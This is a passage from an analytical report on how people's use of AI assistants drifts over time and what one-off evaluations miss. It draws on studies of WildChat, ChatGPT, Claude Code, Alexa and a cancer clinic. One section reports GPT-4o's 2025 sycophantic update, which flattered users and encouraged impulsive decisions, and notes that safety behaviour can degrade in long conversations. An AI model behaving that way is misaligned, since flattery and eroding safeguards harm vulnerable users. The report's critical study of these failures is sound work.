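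Comparing each message with the same person's earlier ones keeps changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, did this with the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users, from April 2023 to May 2024. They used a version of the data that separates the request itself ("a template email for school") from the wording around it ("I need..."). A language model turned each part into a list of numbers, and they measured the distance between two messages as one minus their cosine similarity.

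If a new message was far enough from all of a person's earlier types, it counted as a new type. For 2,032 regular users, the average number of types after i conversations closely followed two curves:

Types of request ≈ 0.645 i + 0.898

Types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After five conversations, this gives about four types of request and two types of wording. After 20, it gives about 14 types of request but still only three or four types of wording. People keep making new types of request but quickly settle into a few ways of wording them. A new type of request isn't necessarily a new area of life, though, since a story about a shipwreck and a story about a dragon may count as two types.

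Users' wording didn't become more alike as they gained experience. The average distance between two people's wording stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08–0.11 between one person's successive messages. Each person settled on their own way of asking, so researchers can't assume that everyone with a year of experience has learned the same things.

People tended to reuse words from their first conversations. Those who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues suspect that early attempts shape later habits, but some people are simply more polite. Their statistical model tries to account for such differences by giving each user a personal baseline. However, whether someone said "please" early on doesn't change over time, so the model can't really separate the effect of the first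 conversations from lifelong manners. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data can't establish causes.

Users of the site began to vary their wording again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so their habits were not permanent. If this is typical, drift may come in bursts after new releases, with long stable periods between them. A six-month study could easily fall within one of those periods.

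### InVivoGPT: more topics and more personal use

The 300 ChatGPT histories in InVivoGPT contain about 825,000 exchanges, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. Karnam and colleagues analysed about 756,000 of them, dating from January 2023 to October 2025, and tracked several measures month by month. Most of the changes in these measures came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

| Measure | Earlier level | Later level |
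|---|---|---|
| Diversity of a donor's topics in a month | About 1.0 (May 2024) | 1.7 (mid-2025) |
| Donors who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month | Around 40% (May 2024) | Nearly 70% (mid-2025) |
| Companion exchanges as a share of the average donor's exchanges | 5.7% (May 2024) | 9.1% (mid-2025) |
| Donors who revealed personal data in a month | 60–70% (early in the record) | Over 90% |
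| Conversations in which the donor followed a suggestion | About 11% (before GPT-4o) | Almost 50% |
| ChatGPT's messages with human-like language | About 30% (mid-2024) | Around 60% (end of the record) |
| Donors' messages that treated ChatGPT like a person | 20–30% | 20–30% |

A diversity score of 1.0 corresponds to e^1.0, or about 2.7, equally common topics, and 1.7 corresponds to about 5.5, so the typical range of topics roughly doubled in a year. But the score also tends to rise when people have more conversations, and Karnam and colleagues don't report adjusting for that.

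The same problem affects the companion figure. An exchange counted as companion use if the person treated ChatGPT as an equal in a social or emotional conversation, rather than as an adviser or an assistant. If one conversation in 20 is of this kind, someone with 10 conversations a month has a 40% chance of having at least one, and someone with 23 has a 69% chance. The whole rise from 40% to nearly 70% could come from people using ChatGPT more, with no change in how they use it. These monthly counts are realistic, since the donors averaged roughly 20 conversations a month over the whole record.

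The share of exchanges that took place in companion conversations depends less on volume than the share of people does, and it rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Even that may overstate the change, because companion conversations also grew longer, so each contributed more exchanges. The increase is probably real, but it is much less dramatic than a jump from 40% to 70% of people.

Companion use made up 14.2% of all exchanges in the dataset, more than the average donor's share at either date, which suggests that people who used ChatGPT this way wrote a disproportionate number of messages. Roleplay accounted for 43.3% of companion conversations and mental health for 24.3%, so the category includes very different uses, such as playing a detective in an invented city and asking for help with a panic attack.

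The rise in followed suggestions has a similar weakness. A conversation counted if the person followed at least one suggestion, so longer conversations had more chances to qualify. If people follow a suggestion in 10% of exchanges, at least one followed suggestion will appear in 27% of three-exchange conversations and 65% of ten-exchange conversations. After GPT-4o, conversations with followed suggestions became longer and the model proposed next steps more often, so the increase is weak evidence that people became more willing to follow them.

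The human-like language is easier to interpret, because Karnam and colleagues measured ChatGPT's messages and the donors' messages separately. ChatGPT's use of phrases such as "I am glad" roughly doubled, while the donors' own language stayed about the same. But the measure of the donors' language mostly counts words such as "you" and "please", so it could miss someone who gradually became attached to ChatGPT without writing differently.

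The monthly figures also don't describe the same people throughout. The average donor's record covered about two years, while the analysis ran for almost three, so many donors must have started after January 2023, and they could have had different habits from earlier donors. Even when a study follows individuals, averaging whoever was active each month can make a change in who uses the assistant look like a change in how people use it.

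### Why the two studies disagree

The studies overlap for only a few months. Hicke and Tomlinson's data ends in September 2024, and most of the widening in InVivoGPT took place between May 2024 and mid-2025, so both could be right. People may narrow their use in the first months, once they know what works, and widen it later when the assistant improves or something new happens in their lives.

Selection probably explains part of the difference, because InVivoGPT's entry rule left out people who soon gave up. But it doesn't explain all of it, since even Copilot's most active users narrowed their range of uses.

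The researchers also divided time differently. Hicke and Tomlinson compared equal numbers of active days, while Karnam and colleagues compared calendar months. This choice can reverse the result for a single person. Suppose a man uses an assistant on four days in his first month and asks about three topics. A year later he uses it on 20 days a month and covers six topics, but he stays with each topic for several days, so any four active days include at most two. His range has doubled when measured over a month, but narrowed from three topics to two when measured over four active days.

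A study should report changes in use both over equal numbers of active days and over calendar months. Comparing equal numbers of active days shows whether someone brings more variety to each session. Comparing calendar months shows how much of a person's life involves the assistant, which is closer to what most people mean by growing reliance.

The products were also suited to different uses. Bing Copilot was closely tied to a search engine, and about half of its conversations were still simple factual questions at the end of the study. ChatGPT gained more natural voice conversation and the ability to work with images. Companion use made up 35.2% of InVivoGPT's audio exchanges, compared with 13.7% of its other exchanges. Voice may encourage people to talk to ChatGPT socially, or people who want company may be more likely to choose voice.

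It is still unclear whether health questions become more common over time. Copilot users of all activity levels showed no consistent change in the subjects they raised, apart from a slight drop in small talk among the most active. In InVivoGPT, the share of conversations about health was a third higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while the share about programming was about half as large. That comparison doesn't control for who donated the conversations or when they took place. Programmers among the donors may also have moved their coding to another tool, which alone would raise the share of health questions.

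Karnam and colleagues could settle much of this by reanalysing their data before they delete it. They could take donors with at least two years of history, divide each person's record into six-month blocks, and sample the same number of conversations from each block. If people's range narrows in the first block and widens in later ones, the two studies are compatible. If it never widens in these equal samples, most of the growth in InVivoGPT came from heavier use.

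### ChatGPT's shift towards personal use

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use. The economist David Deming, a co-author, reports in his newsletter, Forklightning, that non-work messages grew eightfold between June 2024 and June 2025, reaching 73% of the total. The total number of work messages also grew, but only 3.4 times. Because the comparison runs from one June to the next, the school year and summer holidays can't explain much of the change.

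According to Deming, more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use of ChatGPT came from within groups of people who signed up at about the same time. He concludes that people send relatively more personal messages the longer they use it. This is the strongest evidence against treating the Copilot result as a general rule, because newcomers account for less than a third of the shift on ChatGPT.

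A shift within a group of people who signed up at the same time doesn't quite prove that individuals changed, because the group's active members change as people leave or use ChatGPT less. The study also covers only consumer accounts. If a woman's employer gives her a company account and she moves her work messages there, they disappear from the data and her personal account looks more personal. Tracking sign-up groups also can't separate the effects of growing experience from those of changes in the product.

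A category's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in a year. But total messages grew by a factor of about 5.8 (0.47 × 3.4 + 0.53 × 8), so the number of technical messages more than doubled.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises the same study of 1.5 million conversations, reports that groups of users became more active over time. OpenAI attributes this growth partly to better models and partly to people discovering new uses.

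It is less clear how much more time the average person spends with an assistant. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, only about 6% more than in March. Daily time in Google's Gemini app rose by roughly 120% to 11 minutes. Both averages include millions of newcomers, who may use the apps less and hide growth among established users. Epoch AI thinks individuals are probably using these systems much more intensely, but calls the evidence limited.

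OpenAI now regularly updates its *Signals individual data* (2026), which cover individual accounts from July 2024 to September 2026 and include every season at least twice. The data leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so programmers who switch to Codex will appear to do less technical work.

### What longer-standing Claude users do differently

In Anthropic's March report, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to use Claude for work. They were also less likely to give it a whole task with little back-and-forth. Their use was slightly more varied, with the ten most common tasks making up 20.7% of it, compared with 22.2% for newer users.

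Claude users who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. The trend at ChatGPT appears to run the other way, but OpenAI's researchers followed sign-up groups over time, whereas Anthropic compared groups at one date. Suppose the earlier group started at 30% and has since risen to 38%, while the newest users start at 44%. Claude use would then be growing more personal with experience too, even though the comparison between groups shows the opposite.

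The tasks suggest that much of the difference comes from different kinds of people joining at different times. Requests from users who had, on average, been using the assistant longest included AI research and managing code with git, a tool for tracking changes to software. Requests from the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores. It seems unlikely that many people started with haikus and later moved on to AI research.

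In its June report, Anthropic found that the share of conversations that are personal rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This weekly swing is more than twice as large as the gap between Claude's newest users and those who joined a year ago. Researchers therefore have to measure a person's use over whole weeks before calling a change drift.

### Letting a coding agent work without approval

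Coding agents show reliance more directly than chat does, because the software records whether the user checked an action before it happened. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 study in which new users let Claude Code run entirely without approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often.

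*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Experienced users may be supervising differently, by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong rather than approving each step.

But a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean closer attention, because each turn may contain more actions. If users have a 0.5% chance of interrupting each action, they will interrupt about 5% of turns with ten actions and 9.5% of turns with 20. Doubling the length of a turn could produce nearly the whole increase. Interruptions per action would be a better measure of how closely people supervise an agent.

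Part of the rise in automatic approval may also have little to do with growing trust. Anthropic points out that some people may be changing the default to the setting they prefer as they get to know the product. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so the longest records lasted about five months. Claude also improved during that time, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they counted as experienced.

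A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, an average of fewer than two sessions per person. The sample shows how people use the tool in general, but it contains too little data on most individuals to show whether they approve less over time.

More experience with Claude doesn't always go with more delegation. Longer-standing chat users hand over whole tasks less often than newer ones, while experienced Claude Code users let the agent act more freely. The product also matters, even when the model is the same. Among conversations with Claude's Sonnet models, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher than those in the chat and Cowork products on Anthropic's five-point scale of how much decision-making is left to Claude. A person could start delegating more on the day they switch products, without any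 gradual change in their attitude to AI.

### Nine months with Alexa

A much smaller study, *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026), closely followed one Italian woman with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. She used an older version of Alexa that treats most requests as separate commands, so the results may not apply to assistants built on language models.

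The amount of use hardly changed, at roughly 600 to 850 interactions in most months, but communication between the woman and Alexa improved. At first she had to repeat about 20% of her commands after a failure, and by the end fewer than 10%. She had learned, for instance, that Alexa still responded when she called it "Alessa". Updates to Alexa's speech recognition may also explain some of the improvement.

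Senette also noted that the woman became more sociable with the device. She began to wish it good morning and good night, asked how it was, and called it "my Alexa". Yet the log shows no clear trend in the share of social interactions, which stayed between about 10% and 16% a month (correlation with time 0.38, p = .31). With only nine monthly figures, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a gradual rise could go undetected. The conversations may also have changed in meaning without changing in number. A count would miss this because it records a greeting the same way whether the person sees the device as a new gadget or as something of her own.

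### People, user base or product?

The evidence is strongest for changes in who uses Copilot and changes to ChatGPT itself. It is harder to show that individuals changed how they use an assistant, because only a few of these studies compare people with their own past, and the assistants were changing at the same time. The table gives the most likely main cause of each finding and the evidence that could overturn that judgement.

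| Finding | Most likely main source | What could change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot conversations shift from simple facts to writing and research | User base | Evidence that many individuals changed in opposite directions |
| Each Copilot user brings fewer kinds of task over time | People | A longer record in which the range widens again |
| People settle on a few ways of wording requests | People, who form habits early and keep them | Similar data from named accounts instead of internet addresses |
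| WildChat users vary their wording again after moving to GPT-4 | Product, with people responding to it | Signs that those who switched were already experimenting |
| ChatGPT's own language becomes more human-like | Product | Little, since the donors' language stayed about the same |
| InVivoGPT donors follow more suggestions | Product | A rise in the share of suggestions that people accept |
| InVivoGPT donors cover more topics and use ChatGPT more as a companion | Unclear: people, product and heavier use are mixed | The same donors compared over equal numbers of conversations |
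| ChatGPT use becomes more personal | People or product more than user base | Evidence that work users left or moved to company accounts |
| Longer-standing Claude users do more work and have fewer personal conversations | User base | Records of the same people from when they signed up |
| Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance | People and product together | The same people using an unchanged version of the agent |

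## What one-off evaluations miss and what they catch

Every one-off evaluation holds at least five things fixed. If any of them changes, a result that was accurate on the day of the test can be misleading a year later.

| What the test holds fixed | Drift that makes the result out of date | Cheapest way to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company changes the model, its memory or its tone | Run the same test again after each update |
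| Kind of user | Newcomers differ from the people in the test | Compare the test's participants with a fresh sample of users |
| Mix of tasks | People bring more personal or higher-stakes questions | Label a fresh sample of conversations |
| Conversation length | Conversations get longer, or continue for weeks through the assistant's memory | Measure length in a fresh sample, then test at that length |
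| Skill and habits | People get better at asking, check less or lose practice | Measure the same people again, with and without the assistant |

Only the last row requires researchers to follow individuals. For the rest, they can take a new sample or repeat the test.

A change in the mix of tasks can alter an evaluation's result even if the model stays the same. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of factual questions well but only 70% of personal ones. If personal questions make up 10% of use, its overall score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70, or 92.5%. If their share rises to 30%, the score falls to 87.5%. If evaluators publish the two scores separately, anyone can recalculate the overall score from new usage data. This works only while the questions within each category stay similar, and would fail if personal questions shifted from dating to medication.

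### Attachment after five weeks, dependence after a year

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested how talking to an assistant about personal matters affects how people feel about it. In July and August 2024, they gave 89 adults an account with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. They asked these participants to discuss social or emotional topics with the assistant for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. Another 60 people used the internet and AI as usual. Both groups answered the same questions six times.

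Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference of 33 percentage points is the estimated effect of the assigned conversations, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 64 points. The percentages look large because most people started low on a five-point scale, where moving from 1 to 2 is a 100% increase. At the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached to their assistant.

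Dependence rose by about 9% in the first group and 10% in the second, and neither rise was statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the conversations increased dependence, but the confidence interval for the difference, −12 to +10 points, is too wide to rule out an increase.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* reports a follow-up survey of 114 of these people in August 2025, with ten questions about problematic use, such as losing sleep over AI or hiding how much they use it. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI a year earlier tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55). In the statistical model, using AI for emotional purposes accounted for about 60% of this link, and frequency of use for 18%.

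The researchers asked about emotional purposes and problematic use only in 2025, so the survey can't show whether either had risen or which came first. The two measures also overlap a little, because one covers using AI to manage feelings and the other covers turning to it to relieve anxiety. The link remained when the researchers dropped the overlapping question.

The surveys did repeat some other questions, including five about dependence.

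| Average score of the same 114 people | Before the trial | After five weeks | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Motivation to use AI (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Positive attitudes towards AI (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |

Dependence did rise. The rise was not statistically significant over the first five weeks, but it was over the following year and over the whole period. More than a third of the total rise, 0.32 of 0.86 points, still came in those five weeks, which were less than a tenth of the time. A trial with about 240 people would have had an 80% chance of detecting a 0.32-point rise. For dependence, the trial's small sample seems to have been a bigger problem than its length.

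The study's length mattered more for motivation. If the study had ended after five weeks, the researchers would have reported that people had become significantly more motivated to use AI, but a year later almost all of that increase had disappeared.

The follow-up can't show what caused the rise in dependence. The people who had held the assigned conversations did not score significantly differently from the others (7.06 on average, against 6.58). The assistants changed during the year, and so did the participants' lives. For example, 25 people who had reported no mental-health condition in 2024 reported one in 2025. The average score was still close to 5, the lowest possible, and only 41% of people scored higher than at the start. People who returned for the follow-up were older and less impulsive than those who didn't, and fewer of them had reported a mental-health condition in 2024, so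 the survey may have missed some of the people most at risk.

### A year in five cancer clinics

The best argument for a long study is that some changes take months to appear. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change in a hospital system with five sites in North America. The study covered the first twelve months of an AI tool that drafts radiation treatment plans. The tool is not a chatbot, but it raises the same question of what happens to a skill when software does most of the work.

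The study involved 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans. The researchers logged use of the tool and watched people work with it in 52 sessions, asking them to think aloud. They also held 24 interviews between month 2 and month 11, and five workshops.

In the first months, staff completed plans 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. An evaluation at that point would have been favourable. But the researchers noticed that a dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the tool's version. By month 9, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In a workshop, a couple of them made a plan without the tool at the researchers' request and took longer than they used to.

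This last comparison relies on memory, since the researchers report no timed test from before the tool arrived. The study also had no comparison group. Partway through the year, after staff raised concerns, the researchers added a feature that showed who had made each decision about a plan and why, so the results from the later months are for a different version of the tool. Some quotations carry participant numbers that don't appear in the list of participants, which makes it harder to count how many people reported each problem.

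The study is still a good reason to suspect that early gains can hide a loss of skill, much as the Rice students' first hopes for the iPhone gave way to disappointment. But a usage log would have missed the loss too, because it would have shown people using the tool regularly and finishing sooner. The most direct way to detect it would have been a timed test of manual planning at the start and every three months. Each test would be a one-off evaluation, and repeating it with the same people would make the series a long-term study.

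### Changes within days or weeks

Some changes appear much sooner. *Tailored to you* reports a trial in which 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. One had no information about the user, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a questionnaire.

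Feelings of closeness rose in all three groups, by about 0.15 points per session, and people disclosed more as the days went on. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness, but the number of disclosures counted rose faster with the version that remembered earlier conversations. People didn't report this difference, so a questionnaire alone would have missed it.

Testing only the first session would have given a misleading picture of how people respond to personalised advice. After that session, people with the questionnaire-based version were 0.39 points less inclined to take its advice than people with the plain version. The gap then shrank by about 0.05 points per session, so roughly half remained on day five.

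All three groups talked to an AI model, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. The topics also changed daily, and participants may have disclosed more on some than on others. Closeness ratings can't keep rising at this rate because the scale has a maximum, and five days are too few to show where they level off.

Rani and colleagues found a benefit that did not carry over to unaided work. In their month-long study of misinformation, talking to the AI system raised accuracy by 22 points in the first session, 15 in week 2 and 26 in week 4. People were already very willing to accept its corrections, changing their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer. The three gains show no steady trend, so they are weak evidence that people came to agree with the system more over time.

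If the conversations had taught people to spot fake news, their accuracy at the start of each later session should have risen, but it was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in the first session, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy clearly declined only on the unaided test right after each conversation, almost entirely because people did worse on fake items. Tiredness or having just relied on the system may explain part of this decline, but the cause is uncertain because the study had no group that took the same tests without AI. A single session would have shown a large benefit but not that the skill wasn't developing.

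First impressions can also be too negative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer study in which people found an AI tool even more useful once they had learned to customise it. The paper also warns that novelty can inflate ratings in short tests. Because first-week ratings can be too low or too high, researchers can't correct them by simply lowering them.

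A study lasting a few weeks may be long enough to get past first impressions. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already used an AI companion to chat with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companion at first, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. However, they may have been transferring old expectations to the new chatbot, and people without a companion might take longer or respond differently.

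### Failures that appeared after release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the results of standard tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

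A year-long panel would have been far too slow to help. A one-off test could probably have caught the problem if it had given the model bad plans and angry messages and checked whether the model encouraged them.

Usage drift still contributed, because it affected what OpenAI thought to test. The company says users were bringing its assistant very personal problems more often than a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone formatting a spreadsheet. A regular sample of conversations could have shown OpenAI that use was changing and that the company needed a new test.

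In its first statement, which a user reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a man might ask whether to quit his job, give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up, and regret quitting a month later, but the company's data would include only the thumbs-up.

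Long conversations cause a different failure. In an August 2025 blog post, OpenAI wrote that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards, according to an OpenAI example quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, an Ars Technica article. A test that scores only the first reply would miss this failure.

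Long use is riskier even without such degradation, because it gives a rare failure more chances to occur. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is dangerous. A test of 200 replies has an 82% chance of finding none, since 0.999²⁰⁰ is about 0.82. Someone who receives 500 replies on such topics has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Testers need to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in a conversation to distinguish degradation from the added risk of receiving more replies.

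OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT to help it recognise when risk may be emerging over time from subtle or changing cues (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). Testing such a feature requires whole conversations, because a single message may contain no sign of danger, but it doesn't necessarily require observing real people for a year.

### When a short test is enough

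If people form habits quickly and keep them, a short test can predict much of what they will do later. The findings on WildChat and Copilot partly support this. People soon settled into a few ways of wording requests, and individual Copilot users changed little over six months. To learn how people phrase questions, a researcher may need only each person's first ten or twenty conversations and another sample after a major update.

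Repeated snapshots, in which researchers draw a new sample of users each time, work better than a panel when the user base is what changes. A snapshot in July includes people who joined in June, whom a panel recruited in January would miss. On Copilot, new users explained most of the overall trend, so snapshots would have described it correctly.

A panel has a statistical advantage for measuring how much an average changes. If σ is the standard deviation of a score, n the number of people measured each time and r the correlation between one person's two scores, the variance of the estimated change is

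Panel: 2σ²(1 − r) / n

Snapshots: 2σ² / n

In the follow-up to the five-week trial, people's motivation scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.75. With that correlation, measuring 100 people twice estimates the average change as precisely as measuring two separate samples of 400 people each. The smaller sample helps a university team that has to pay every participant, but it matters little to a company that can sample millions of accounts.

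Randomised trials can show causes, which logs alone usually can't. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week chatbot trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to different types of interaction and conversation. According to the trial's updated report, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. A year of logs would measure that association more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

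Researchers can both randomise people and follow them for longer. For example, they could randomly switch off an assistant's memory for half of a panel and compare the two halves after six months. If randomising for a whole year is impractical, doing so for one month of the year would still test one cause.

### Comparing the methods by cost and delay

Payments to participants are a smaller part of a long study's cost than one might expect. At the rates they report, Chandra and colleagues paid about $13,000 to the people who finished their five-week trial. Session payments in the five-day personalisation trial came to about $47,000 because it had almost 1,000 participants. The one-year follow-up survey cost $2,280, at $20 per person.

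A year-long panel with 100 finishers would fall within this range. Paying participants $10 a month for logging and $20 an hour for interviews would cost about $19,000 under the interview schedule suggested earlier. Labour is the larger expense, because that schedule allows up to 468 interviews and someone has to keep the logger working and check the classifier throughout the year.

| Method | Cost | Time to a first useful result | What it detects best | What it tends to miss |
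|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long panel with interviews | High, mostly staff time | About three months for early changes, a year or more for slow ones | Changes within individuals, and their reasons | Newcomers, rare harms and causes |
| Repeated snapshots | Low for a company, moderate for outsiders | Days or weeks per round | Shifts in users, tasks and conversation length | Whether the same people changed |
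| Short randomised trial | Moderate to high, depending on its size | Weeks or months | The effect of one feature or kind of use | Slow effects and behaviour outside the assigned tasks |
| Test built from recent real conversations | Moderate to build, low to repeat | Hours or days per model once built | How a new model handles realistic requests | What people do with the answers |
| Simulated users | Low | Hours or days | Possible failures in long or dangerous conversations | How often real people have such conversations |

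Tests built from real conversations go out of date more slowly if researchers keep replacing the conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real chats to test whether models follow guidelines for social AI. Its conversations have at most five turns, and the earlier replies in them come from ChatGPT, whichever model is being tested. The test therefore can't show how a model's own replies would have steered the conversation. For example, it won't reveal whether a model makes people dependent by gradually discouraging them from asking friends.

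*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) similarly criticizes most existing tests for scoring single replies. An offer to help again tomorrow is harmless on its own, but it could foster dependence if it ends every conversation for months and the assistant never encourages the user to try alone. A panel could supply examples of such patterns from consenting participants, and testers could then check new models for them without waiting another year.

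Simulated users are language models that play the part of a person. They let researchers study situations that would be unethical to create with real people, such as a month of conversations between a depressed teenager and a chatbot that agrees with everything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become unrealistic over long periods, tend to reproduce stereotypes and can't reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data. Real use also often changes because the person's life changes between sessions, and the model playing the user would have to invent those changes.

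Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of mental-health problems ten times. If all ten occur in one conversation, the user may just be curious, but if they are spread over ten weekly conversations, they may point to a more serious problem. A simulation can quickly test whether an assistant with memory responds differently in the two cases, but real logs are needed to measure how many people follow the second pattern.

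For most questions about a new model, testers should start with a one-off evaluation and a recent sample of conversations. A panel is worth running to study how the model affects people, especially when the effect may build slowly or people may not notice it.

### When the model has already retired

The most practical objection to a year-long study is that its results describe a product that no longer exists. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before May 2025. At that pace, the study would span five versions of the assistant, and its final report would appear after a sixth. A company deciding whether to release a model next week also can't wait a year for results.

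Shorter studies have the same problem to a lesser degree, because analysis and publication also take time. Chandra and colleagues finished their trial in August 2024 and published it in April 2025. At the same pace of updates, the assistant would have been updated about three times in between. Only automatic tests and the company's own data are available soon enough to inform a release decision.

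The objection applies fully to findings about what a model does. If participants in a panel received too much flattery in March, we can learn little from that about the model they are using in December. The objection also applies to exact figures, so there is no reason to expect the same 0.86-point rise in dependence with different assistants.

Findings about people may last longer. A dosimetrist who stops planning by hand loses practice whichever version of the software does the work. A better version could speed up the loss by giving her fewer reasons to step in. But findings about people can also become outdated, since WildChat users changed their settled ways of asking when they moved to a newer model. A team should therefore give more weight to findings that held across several versions during the year.

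Updates during a panel are also useful. By following the same people through five updates, a team can see whether they check less each time the model improves and whether they become more careful after a bad update, neither of which can be learned from testing one version. The team can publish results every three months, while people are still using the version studied. It can also keep the same skill tests all year, because people take them without the assistant and so the tests don't go out of date when the company replaces the model.
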